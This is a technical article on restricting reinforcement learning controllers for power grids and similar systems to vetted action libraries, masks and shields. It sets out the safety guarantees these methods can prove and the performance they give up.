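# Restricting reinforcement learning controllers to a fixed library of safe actions: effects on safety, interpretability and performance

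## Learned controllers with a fixed list of allowed actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Once trained, the program can act as a controller that reads measurements from a machine or a network at each step and picks an action. Engineers who do not want it to try everything the equipment allows can restrict it to an action library, a fixed list of actions that people vetted before the controller went into service. The controller still decides when to act and which action on the list to take.

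In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) writes that restricting a controller to a predefined set of safe switching actions makes it safer and easier to interpret, but may rule out the best response when conditions change quickly or are unusual. Malik presents this as a limitation of the design but does not measure it. All the controllers in the experiments chose from the same actions, so the results cannot show what a longer list would have added.

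Most of the evidence on fixed action lists comes from power grids. A grid's full action space, meaning every action that the system physically and legally allows, can include tens of thousands of switching operations. A learning program cannot try that many often enough in every situation that matters, so researchers commonly shorten the list before or during training, as *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) notes. A library can therefore serve safety or merely make learning feasible, and a list made for one purpose may not be good for the other.

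### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process. At time $t$ the controller, or agent, observes a state $s_t$, such as the flow on every power line, and takes an action $a_t$ from the set $\mathcal{A}$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, which depends only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a numerical reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$.

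The agent's aim is a high total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less, and the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$ is the discounted return. Two functions describe what a policy can expect, here in the notation of van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field:

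$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

$V$ is the expected return from a state. $Q$ is the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, marked with a star, the two fit together:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big],\qquad V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a),$$

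where $s'$ is the next state.

Suppose a grid is either calm or strained. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step, a switching operation reduces that reward by 0.2, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A calm grid stays calm, so its value is $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. In the strained state, switching restores calm and has the value $0.8+0.9\times10=9.8$. Waiting earns 1, but half the time a blackout follows and ends all further reward. Otherwise the grid stays strained, so the value of waiting is $1+0.9\times0.5\times9.8\approx5.4$. Switching therefore has the higher $Q$-value, even though waiting has the higher immediate reward.

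If switching is removed from the library, the agent can only wait, and the value of the strained state falls from 9.8 to about 1.8. The difference of 8 is the optimality gap, which is the best expected return with the full action space minus the best expected return within the library. The gap is zero when the agent starts from calm, so a test that never left calm conditions would show no loss in return from using the library.

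Real grids have too many states for a table of values, so a neural network represents the policy, the value function or both. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the most common training method in the grid studies; 11 of the 26 controllers that van der Sar and colleagues reviewed used it. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one update.

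### Why switching is cheap and choosing is hard

A transmission grid carries electricity over long distances at high voltage. Its lines meet at substations, which also connect generators and consumers (loads) to the grid. Lines, generators and loads attach to conductors inside the substation called busbars. The simulated grids in this research have two busbars per substation. A substation is a single electrical node when everything is attached to one busbar, but dividing the attachments between both turns it into two nodes and changes how the grid is connected.

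Grid operators cannot send power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer, because flows follow Kirchhoff's laws. *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021) explains that, under these laws, the power entering any node equals the power leaving it. Operators can change the flows only by changing the network.

Line loading, written ρ, is the current on a line divided by its limit. When ρ is above 1, the line is overloaded. It heats up, sags towards the ground and may damage equipment, so it has to be disconnected if the overload lasts. Its power then shifts to other lines and may overload those in turn, which is called a cascading failure. Operators guard against this by maintaining N-1 security, meaning the grid can stay within its limits after losing any single component. A grid can be insecure even when every line is below its limit, if losing one line would overload another.

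Grid operators can relieve an overload through redispatch, paying some power stations to produce more and others less. They can also use a topology action, which opens or closes a line or moves elements between the busbars of a substation. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks designed with grid operators, describes topology actions as virtually free because they only require someone to activate a switch remotely. It adds that operators disagree about how often equipment can switch without wearing out. The French grid operator RTE and the European coordination centre Coreso already use topology actions in part, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*.

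The difficulty lies in the number of options. Take a substation with four lines, one generator and one load. Each of the six elements can go on either busbar, which makes $2^6=64$ arrangements, or 32 once mirror images count as one. Three of the 32 strand the generator, the load or both on a busbar without a line, so 29 remain. In general, a substation with $n$ elements, $k$ of which are not lines, has

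$$2^{\,n-1}-(2^{k}-1)$$

arrangements by the formula in van der Sar and colleagues' survey. Each extra line roughly doubles the count. Their test grid with 14 substations has 178 such actions and the one with 36 substations has 66,810. Most of that jump comes from the size of individual substations: Marchesini and colleagues report that a single one can have more than 65,000 configurations.

Actions also combine over time, so three successive choices from 66,810 actions make about 300 trillion possible sequences. An action that looks poor alone may make a good one possible later. Conventional optimisation does not scale to the whole problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the grid grows.

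### Four ways to restrict a controller

A fixed library is one of several restrictions that engineers can impose on a controller, and a single example can show how they differ. In this example, the busiest line of a small grid has a loading of 0.97. The equipment allows four actions: do nothing, rearrange substation 4 in pattern A, rearrange it in pattern B, or open line 3. For each action, a simulation predicts the highest line loading at the next step.

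Because the library is the same in every state, it can exclude the best action and allow a harmful one on the same day. The engineers left pattern B out months ago because in their studies it often made a load depend on a single line, but today it would be the best choice. They included opening line 3 because it is harmless on most days, although today it would cause an overload.

An action mask is a state-dependent rule that sets the probability of some actions to zero before the controller chooses. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule with a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$, equal to 1 if a check has verified the action as safe in that state and 0 otherwise. The masked policy is

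$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\varphi(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)}\pi(a'\mid s)},$$

where $\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)$ is the set of actions that pass. The remaining probabilities keep their proportions and again add up to 1.

A shield is a component, separate from the learned policy, that checks each action the policy proposes. If an action fails the check, the shield vetoes it and executes a fallback action instead. In the same notation, the system executes $a$ if $\varphi(s,a)=1$ and the fallback action $\psi(s)$ otherwise.

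The table covers a mask and a shield, each applied separately to a policy that already chooses only from the library. An action passes the check if it keeps all loadings at or below 1. If an action fails, the shield substitutes the do-nothing action.

| Action | Predicted highest loading | Library only | Library and mask | Library and shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.99 | 20% | 40% | 70% |
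| Pattern A | 0.93 | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Pattern B | 0.85 | not in library | not in library | not in library |
| Open line 3 | 1.20 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The mask and the shield both keep line 3 closed, but they produce different behaviour. The mask redistributes the forbidden half of the probability among the remaining actions in proportion to their original probabilities, whereas the shield moves all of it to the fallback. A shield can instead choose a replacement at random from the safe actions or, where distance between actions is meaningful, use the nearest safe one. Masking can also take more computation, because it has to check every action in the library at every step, while a shield with a fixed fallback can check only the proposed action, provided that the fallback is safe.

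Krasowski and colleagues require every replacement action to pass the same check as any other action. In Malik's implementation, the library holds "do nothing" and one disconnection per line, which makes 21 actions on a grid with 20 lines. The shield substitutes "do nothing" for any action that it predicts will push a line's loading above 0.98, but doing nothing may not relieve a line that is already overloaded.

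Under Krasowski and colleagues' definition, the check may reject a safe action but must never pass an unsafe one, so the verified actions are a subset of the safe ones. Whether a check meets this standard in practice depends on the system model it uses.

The fourth restriction is a penalty in the reward. During training, the agent loses, say, 10 points whenever a line overloads. Line 3 stays on the list of allowed actions that afternoon, and the designers rely on the agent having learned to avoid it.

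### Why a penalty alone guarantees nothing

When unsafe actions are only penalised, an agent that maximises expected return will still take one if its benefit outweighs the expected penalty. For example, if an action has a 1% chance of causing an overload and the penalty for an overload is 10, the expected penalty is 0.1. If the action also saves 0.2 in operating costs, the best policy under that reward is to take the risk every time, so an agent can behave this way without any fault in its learning.

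A larger penalty for a bad action changes the agent's trade-off but leaves other problems. The agent learns that an action is bad largely by taking it, which is tolerable in a simulator but less so on a live grid. After training, a policy that chooses at random according to its probabilities may still give the bad action a small chance. If that chance is one in a thousand at each five-minute step, the chance of taking the action at least once in a week (2,016 steps) is about 87%. A controller that always takes its top-ranked action avoids this source of risk, but its ranking can be wrong in states unlike those it trained on.

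Krasowski and colleagues add that designers may write the reward badly, leaving out a detail that the agent then exploits, and that an agent can learn to act safely while neglecting its task. They still consider soft constraints useful where unsafe actions do little damage, because such methods need no explicit model of the system.

More refined versions adjust the penalty automatically. In constrained reinforcement learning the algorithm maximises

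$$J_R-\sum_i\lambda_i\,(V_{C_i}-\tau_i),$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $V_{C_i}$ the expected total of some safety cost, $\tau_i$ its permitted limit and $\lambda_i$ a weight that serves as the penalty. Marchesini and colleagues trained a version of PPO in this way on the 14-substation grid with 50 actions, the easiest level of their benchmark. One variant penalised lost supply and the splitting of the grid into islands, the other overloaded lines. The agents controlled the grid poorly and still often exceeded the limits. Their overloads were even more severe than those of agents without the constraints, which the researchers tentatively put down to the difficulty of the constrained training problem. One algorithm on one small grid does not condemn the whole approach, but the result is a plain case of a safety term in the objective without safety in the behaviour.

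### Grid2Op and the L2RPN competitions

Nearly all the grid experiments run on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that RTE developed. It computes the state of a grid in five-minute steps, with changing demand, wind and solar output, and planned maintenance. By default, an agent may reconfigure one substation and switch one line per step, and must then wait before changing the same element again. A line that stays overloaded for several steps disconnects automatically. The episode ends in "game over" if any load or generator loses its connection to the grid. Agents can simulate an action before taking it, but they cannot see future demand or line failures.

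RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions on this problem in 2019. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' account of the 2020 NeurIPS edition, describes the scoring that later work adopted. An agent scores −100 if the grid blacks out immediately, 0 if it only matches the result of doing nothing, and 80 if it keeps the grid running to the end. It can earn up to 20 more points, for a maximum of 100, by also minimising energy losses.

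The 2020 score was an average over 24 simulated weeks, and no entrant earned any of the last 20 points. The winning team, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, scored 59.26 in one track and 51.06 in the other. Performance varied considerably between weeks, and in the first track even the leading agents failed to finish nine of them. The score also doesn't count overloads that the grid survives, so it measures endurance and cost more than whether an agent acts safely at every step.

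That first track included an opponent, a simulated adversary that disconnects heavily loaded lines at random times. Agents must cope with these sudden losses, but this is a weaker test than N-1 security, which considers the loss of each component in turn. Marchesini and colleagues list full N-1 testing among the improvements the simulators still need.

Most agents in these studies are idle most of the time because they may act only above an activation threshold, typically a line loading of about 0.95. Below it, the system does nothing or follows simple rules, such as reconnecting a line. This activation rule is a severe state-dependent restriction, and its effect can exceed that of the learning algorithm. On the 14-substation grid, Marchesini and colleagues found that PPO kept the grid running for 74% of a simulated month without such a rule and 99% with it. For a deep Q-network, which learns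 $Q$-values with a neural network, the rule raised survival from 7% to 86%. The threshold level also matters. PPO agents that van der Sar and colleagues trained and tested at a threshold of 0.8 completed 13% of their episodes, compared with 79% at 0.95. Two libraries are therefore hard to compare if their agents use different thresholds.

Two agents that involve no learning serve as baselines. The do-nothing agent never changes the grid. Above the activation threshold, the greedy agent simulates each allowed action one step ahead and picks the one with the lowest maximum line loading. It is surprisingly hard to beat. In van der Sar and colleagues' tests on the 14-substation grid without an opponent, the greedy agent completed every episode, while the do-nothing agent survived 21% of the time steps and PPO 87%. With an opponent, the greedy agent survived 9%, the do-nothing agent 2%, and PPO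 about 5%, or 6% if it had trained against the opponent.

The greedy agent needed about 370 milliseconds per decision to go through 133 actions, compared with 2 milliseconds for PPO. At the same time per action, a list of 66,810 would take about three minutes of each five-minute step, even without counting the slower simulation of a larger grid. A short library is therefore useful even to an agent that does not learn. In the second track of the 2020 competition, an expert system that ran simulations over an ordered list of 200 switching actions came second with 49.32 points, less than two points behind Baidu's trained agent.

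## What can be proved about the safety of shields

A short action library speeds up a controller but is not necessarily safe. The strongest guarantees are for shields that a program computes from a model of the system before the controller goes into service. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced such shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They proved that a shielded controller never breaks a stated safety rule, however badly it has learned, as long as the model covers everything the real system can do.

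### Computing a shield as a game

The method starts with a specification, a precise statement of what must never happen. Alshiekh and colleagues write it in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf G$ means "at every step from now on" and $\mathbf X$ means "at the next step". If $o$ stands for "the line is overloaded", the rule that a line must never stay overloaded for three steps in a row is

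$$\mathbf G\,\neg(o\wedge\mathbf X\,o\wedge\mathbf X\mathbf X\,o).$$

A program translates the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and changes state. For this rule, the automaton only has to count consecutive overloaded steps, and it enters the error state when the count reaches three.

The second ingredient is an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states that lists what can follow each action. It needs no probabilities or rewards, and it can leave out anything irrelevant to the specification. It may include behaviour that never occurs in reality, but it must include all behaviour that does.

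Combining the automaton with the abstraction produces a safety game between the controller and the environment. The controller chooses actions, the environment chooses among the outcomes that the abstraction permits, and the controller wins if the play never reaches an error state. A state should be kept only if the controller can win from it whatever outcomes the environment chooses.

The algorithm finds these states by elimination. It begins with the set $W_0$ of all states that do not themselves violate the specification. In each round it discards every state from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state:

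$$W_{i+1}=\{s\in W_i:\ \text{some action } a \text{ has } \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W_i\},$$

where $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ is the set of states that may follow action $a$ in state $s$. When a round discards nothing, the remaining set $W$ is the winning region. In each of its states, the shield allows the actions

$$\mathcal{A}_W(s)=\{a:\ \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W\}.$$

The result is a table of allowed actions, which people can consult directly or condense into a decision tree.

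The safety proof follows from the construction. Every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps the system in $W$, so a system that starts in $W$ never leaves it and the shield always has an action to allow. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, taking that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

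The running example is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The computed shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is itself safe, but opening the valve then could add 6 litres in three seconds, and the level must stay below 100.

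### An overload that leaves no time to wait

The same reasoning applies to a power line. Suppose a line trips (its protection disconnects it) after three overloaded steps in a row, and relieving it takes two consecutive switching steps. At each step the controller can switch or wait. An overload may begin at any time, whatever the controller does.

| State | Overloaded steps so far | Switching steps needed | Switching leads to | Waiting leads to | Removed in | Actions left |
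|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | none | Normal or Fresh | Normal or Fresh | never | switch, wait |
| Fresh | 1 | 2 | Halfway | Late | never | switch |
| Halfway | 2 | 1 | Normal | Tripped | never | switch |
| Late | 2 | 2 | Tripped | Tripped | round 2 | none |
| Tripped | 3 | none | – | – | round 1 | none |

Round 1 removes Tripped, which violates the specification. Round 2 removes Late, because relief needs two more steps and the line will trip after one. Round 3 removes nothing, because Fresh still has an action that leads to Halfway, and Halfway has one that leads to Normal. The winning region therefore contains Normal, Fresh and Halfway. The shield blocks waiting in Fresh because it leads to Late.

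A one-step check, which a grid simulator makes easy, would permit waiting in Fresh because the line would still be in service at the next step, with no rule broken. One step later, the same check would reject both actions because each would trip the line, leaving no safe action.

If relief took three switching steps, round 2 of the elimination would remove every state with two overloaded steps, round 3 would remove Fresh, and round 4 would remove Normal, since an overload could begin there at any moment. The winning region would then be empty, so no controller could guarantee the specification under that model. The engineers would have to do something else, perhaps switch in advance or keep the line's load lower.

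### Before or after the policy's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe shields that act either before or after the policy chooses an action. A preemptive shield is an action mask computed from the safety game, while a post-posed shield uses the game to check the action the policy proposes. The policy can also give a post-posed shield a ranked list of actions. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action, and picks one outside the list only if every listed action is unsafe.

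Both arrangements keep the system inside the winning region, but they suit different controllers. A post-posed shield works with a trained policy that has no input for a list of allowed actions. If the shield is also used during training, the designers must decide what reward to assign to a proposed action that the shield replaced. They can punish the proposal or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. If they credit it, the policy has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and punishment does not guarantee that it will stop either. The shield must therefore stay in place after training.

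A later experiment supports this advice. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shields improved performance during learning in all cases. But in most experiments, the final policies trained with a shield behaved less safely than those trained without one, even when the shield had penalised blocked actions.

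Alshiekh and colleagues tested their own shields on four kinds of task:

- In two small grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or a second moving agent, and in one of them without staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Only unshielded agents received negative total rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the larger world, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best path.
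- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, and with one it never crashed.
- In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out and could not surface early without having rescued a diver. The shield prevented all violations and left the score unchanged.
- In the water tank, shielded and unshielded learners both reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner.

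The shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less to compute. There were no violations, as the proof predicts when the model is right, and in the grid worlds the abstraction was exact. These experiments are therefore more informative about learning speed than about safety under an imperfect model.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

The shields described so far block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In many systems every action carries some risk, so such a shield would block nearly everything or could not exist. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore bases the shield on the probability of a violation rather than on whether one is possible.

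The risk of an action over a horizon of $h$ steps is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within those steps if the controller takes that action now and the safest available actions afterwards. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{risk}_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,m_{h-1}(s').$$

Here $m_h(s)$ is the lowest risk achievable from $s$. It equals 1 if $s$ is unsafe. For a safe state it is 0 when no steps remain and $\min_a\mathrm{risk}_h(s,a)$ otherwise.

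With an absolute threshold $\varepsilon$, the shield allows an action if $\mathrm{risk}_h(s,a)\le\varepsilon$. When every action's risk exceeds $\varepsilon$, Könighofer and colleagues' fallback rule allows only the safest action. The controller therefore always has an action available, but in such a state $\varepsilon$ no longer limits the risk.

Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and allow an action if $\delta\cdot\mathrm{risk}_h(s,a)\le m_h(s)$. A value of 1 allows only the safest actions, and 0 allows all of them. This rule always allows at least one action, but it permits more additional risk in dangerous states than in safe ones. With $\delta=0.5$, it allows an action with a risk of 80% if the safest alternative has a risk of 40%, but blocks an action with a risk of 0.01% if the safest alternative has none.

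In the overload example, suppose that an overload clears by itself with probability 0.9 at each step. Waiting in Fresh trips the line only if the overload persists through both steps, a risk of $0.1\times0.1=0.01$, while switching has a risk of zero. An absolute threshold of 0.05 permits waiting, but under the other rule any positive $\delta$ forbids it. If the controller waits and reaches Late, both actions have a risk of 0.1, which is above the absolute threshold, so the fallback rule applies.

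Jansen and colleagues tested shields with a ten-step horizon on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the unsafe event was being caught by a ghost. Over 300 training episodes in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the player won 4% of games without the shield and 84% with it. With two ghosts in a larger maze, the win rate rose from 4% to 40%, and with three ghosts from 1% to only 7%. With four, the player won no games with or without the shield, although the average score improved with it. Ten steps of foresight were too few to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player, because only bad moves were left by the time the danger came within the horizon, much like with the one-step check in Late.

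### Limits on each step and the total risk

Small risks accumulate, so applying a threshold at every step does not guarantee that the whole operation is safe. If the controller in the overload example always waits in Fresh, each overload has a 1% chance of tripping the line. Over 100 overloads, the chance of at least one trip is about 63%, even though the shield applies its 5% threshold correctly every time.

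The total can be written exactly for a task of $H$ steps when the shield computes each risk to the end of the task:

$$\Pr(\text{violation})=m_H(s_0)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(\mathrm{risk}_{H-t}(s_t,a_t)-m_{H-t}(s_t)\big)\Big],$$

with the sum ending early if a violation occurs. The first term is the risk that even the safest policy would run. Each later term is the extra risk that the controller accepts by not taking the safest action. A threshold of $\varepsilon$ limits each of those terms, so the guaranteed ceiling is $m_H(s_0)+H\varepsilon$. For a day of 288 five-minute steps and a threshold of 1%, the ceiling is at least 2.88, which is no limit on a probability. A shield that looks only a few steps ahead does not provide even this ceiling, because it can count a fatal delay as free of risk.

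*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the problem. A task has three stages. In each of the first two, the controller can take an action with a 10% chance of failure or one with none, and the last stage fails 10% of the time regardless. If the total risk must stay below 20%, the controller can take one risky action, for a total of 19%, but not both, for a total of 27.1%. A threshold of 20% at each step allows both, because each has a computed risk of 19% when the controller reaches it. Whether the second is acceptable depends on what the controller did earlier, which a shield that uses only the current state cannot account for.

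Giving the shield a memory does not fully solve the problem. Heck and colleagues proved that for any total limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a system in which no shield can both keep every controller within the limit and never interfere with a controller that would have stayed within it anyway. A shield for absolute safety, where the limit is 0, does both.

The proof needs only five states, which translate easily to a power grid. A storm hits either a northern or a southern line, with equal probability. In each case one action is harmless and the other is certain to cause a blackout, and the overall probability of a blackout must not exceed 50%. A controller that takes the dangerous action in only one of the two cases has a 50% risk, so it is acceptable. A controller that takes it in both always causes a blackout. If the storm hits the north and the controller proposes the dangerous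 action, the shield cannot observe what the same controller would have done in the south. Blocking the action in either case interferes with an acceptable controller, but allowing it in both lets through the controller that always causes a blackout.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise. It never disturbs an acceptable controller but may let an unacceptable one through. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those situations, so it guarantees the total limit but blocks many harmless policies. Between the two are saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. In the storm example, one such shield allows the reckless action only in the north and another only in the south. Heck and colleagues proved that saturated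 shields always exist, and their method approaches one by gradually adding choices from logged behaviour and keeping only those that preserve the total limit. The shield can also grow while the controller is running, but only between episodes, because updating it during an episode can break the guarantee.

In experiments on four simulated tasks, shields with thresholds at each step often failed to keep the total risk within the limit. In a power-management task, a greedy agent had a 47.9% chance of reaching a bad state. A shield that capped the added risk at each step allowed all of the agent's actions, even when the total limit was 1%. A shield built from logs kept the risk to 1% and allowed 79% of the agent's choices, only slightly more than the 77% allowed by a shield for absolute safety. The difference was larger in a drone delivery task with a limit of 20%, where the shield built from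 logs allowed 66% of choices and the shield for absolute safety allowed 21%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the total in another way. The controller starts with a violation budget equal to the total limit. Each time it acts, it assigns a budget to every state that may come next, and the expected value of these budgets may not exceed the current budget. They prove that every controller that obeys this rule stays within the limit and that every acceptable controller can obey it. This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' result because the controller commits in advance to where it will take its risks. In the storm example, it could assign a budget of 100% to the north and 0% to the south, for an average of 50%.

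### Reducing the computation

The number of states in a system grows exponentially with the number of components, so an exact shield for a large system can take too long to compute. The first remedy is to model only what matters for safety. For one Pac-Man maze, Jansen and colleagues reduced the model from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$ by ignoring which dots the player had eaten. The largest shield still took about six hours to compute on a single processor core.

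Könighofer and colleagues avoid analysing situations that never arise by using an online shield, which works out the risks for the next decision while the controller is still carrying out the last one, for example while a robot travels down a corridor towards a junction. The shield considers everything the other agents might do in the meantime, up to a fixed horizon. The method has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so the researchers recommend it only where the controller can safely pause if the analysis is late. An overloaded line may not allow a pause, since waiting in Fresh is the action that loses the line. The horizon also has to be long enough, and the researchers suggest making it longer than the number of steps between neighbouring decisions.

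The safety rules may also change during operation. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. They divided the visible area into at least 400 cells, any of which might contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every combination of obstacles would mean solving at least $2^{400}$ games, so they computed one shield per cell in advance, which took between about 3 and 19 minutes in total, depending on the resolution. At each step they combined the shields for the obstacles in view by keeping only the actions that all of them allow, then ran the elimination again to remove dead ends. Each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield.

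Such parametric shields could suit a grid whose rules change with the weather or maintenance, if the engineers can list the possible rules beforehand. A rule that nobody anticipated would still require a new computation.

### What the guarantees assume

These proofs all concern a model, and they hold for the real system only if the model is sound. If the protection in the overload example actually trips the line after two overloaded steps, the shield will direct the controller from Fresh to Halfway, and the line will disconnect on the way. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the system does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won from then on, so the shield allows every action and no longer protects the system. Engineers would need a separate alarm for that case.

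Probabilistic shields also need accurate probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields built from estimated probabilities with shields that also allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. With small or moderate amounts of data, the shields that ignored uncertainty often missed the required safety level, while those that allowed for it met the level but with lower rewards. With very little data, the uncertainty was sometimes too large for any such shield to exist. The guarantee held with 95% confidence, so there was up to a 5% chance that the true probabilities lay outside the range considered. The safety levels were measured in only 15 test episodes for each of three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiment.

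Some recent methods learn to estimate risk directly instead of relying on a full model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely, and they report considerably safer training in a simulated city. *ProSh* (2025) describes a similar approach with a formal guarantee that depends on the accuracy of the learned estimate. Accuracy is hardest to ensure early in training and in rare situations, where a guarantee would be most useful.

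The shield must also observe the system correctly. If a faulty meter reads 0.97 when the true loading is 1.02, the shield classifies the line as Normal and permits waiting. In the Seaquest experiment, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the oxygen level and the submarine's depth directly from the simulator, a source that a real controller does not have. Corsi and colleagues dealt with limited vision by treating everything outside the robot's view as an obstacle, and their proof also requires that the real obstacles do not move.

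Finally, the specification has to cover what people care about. If the rule protects one power line but omits its neighbour, the shield will permit a switching action that overloads the neighbour. A safety rule also does not require the controller to achieve anything. Corsi and colleagues' robot never hit an obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck. Proving that a shield is safe therefore does not establish how much return the controller loses by using it.

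### Why individually vetted actions carry no such guarantee

People who vet an action for a library usually check whether it does harm in the situations they examine. Solving the safety game determines whether each state has an action that lets the controller stay safe indefinitely. A library may not meet this second condition even if every action in it passed vetting.

In the overload example, waiting in Fresh makes the trip unavoidable, even though waiting looks like the safest action because it changes nothing and is harmless on most days. A fixed library cannot allow waiting in Normal and forbid it in Fresh. Alshiekh and colleagues make the general point that if the safe actions depend on the state, some model of when each one is safe is indispensable.

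A library can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. The first of the two switching steps relieves nothing by itself, so a reviewer might see no benefit and remove it. Both remaining actions in Fresh would then lead to a trip, and the elimination would remove Fresh and then Normal. This would leave the winning region empty, even though every action still in the library had passed its review.

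Shields that are each correct for their own safety rule can fail when combined. Corsi and colleagues show this in a small system with two rules and a shield for each. In one state, the first shield allows only one action and the second allows only the other, so no action satisfies both. The combined shield must keep the system from reaching that state. Their method therefore repeats the elimination of actions that could lead there after merging the shields' lists of allowed actions.

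Engineers can prove whether a library is enough to guarantee safety by solving the safety game with the library as the controller's complete set of actions. For a given model and specification, the result is either a winning region and a shield that keeps the system inside it, or a proof that the library lacks the actions needed to guarantee safety.

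## What can be proved about the performance given up

A library that is enough to guarantee safety may still reduce the controller's return, and it can never raise the best return available. Every policy that chooses only from a library $L$ is also a policy for the full action space, since nothing obliges a controller to use the extra actions. The best policy in the larger set is therefore at least as good:

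$$V_L^*(s)=\max_{\pi\text{ within }L}V_\pi(s)\;\le\;\max_{\pi}V_\pi(s)=V^*(s).$$

The optimality gap from a starting state $s_0$ is $V^*(s_0)-V_L^*(s_0)$. It compares the best possible policies with and without the restriction to the library, which may be better than any that training finds.

### Bounds on the optimality gap

Finding $V_L^*$ exactly means solving the decision problem again for every candidate library. It is easier to begin with the loss in a single state,

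$$\delta(s)=V^*(s)-\max_{a\in L}Q^*(s,a).$$

This is what the agent loses if it must choose from the library once, in state $s$, and can use the full action space from the next step on. It is zero if the library contains a best action for that state.

The performance difference lemma turns these single losses into a total. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for any two policies. When one of them is optimal, the lemma becomes

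$$V^*(s_0)-V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The proof uses the fact that, on average, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ equals the reward at step $t$ plus $\gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$. After this substitution, every $V^*$ term except the first cancels, and the remaining rewards add up to $V_\pi(s_0)$.

Now let $g$ be the policy that always takes the library action with the highest $Q^*$. Each term in the sum is then $\delta(s_t)$. The best library policy does at least as well as $g$, so

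$$V^*(s_0)-V_L^*(s_0)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_g\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\delta(s_t)\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\max_s\delta(s)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last step replaces every loss with the largest one and uses $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. Zhou and Mannor (2025), in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*, derive this bound for action sets that may differ from state to state, so it also covers action masks. The lemma also shows that the gap from any state $s_0$ is at least $\delta(s_0)$, because even the best library policy loses at least that much at its first step.

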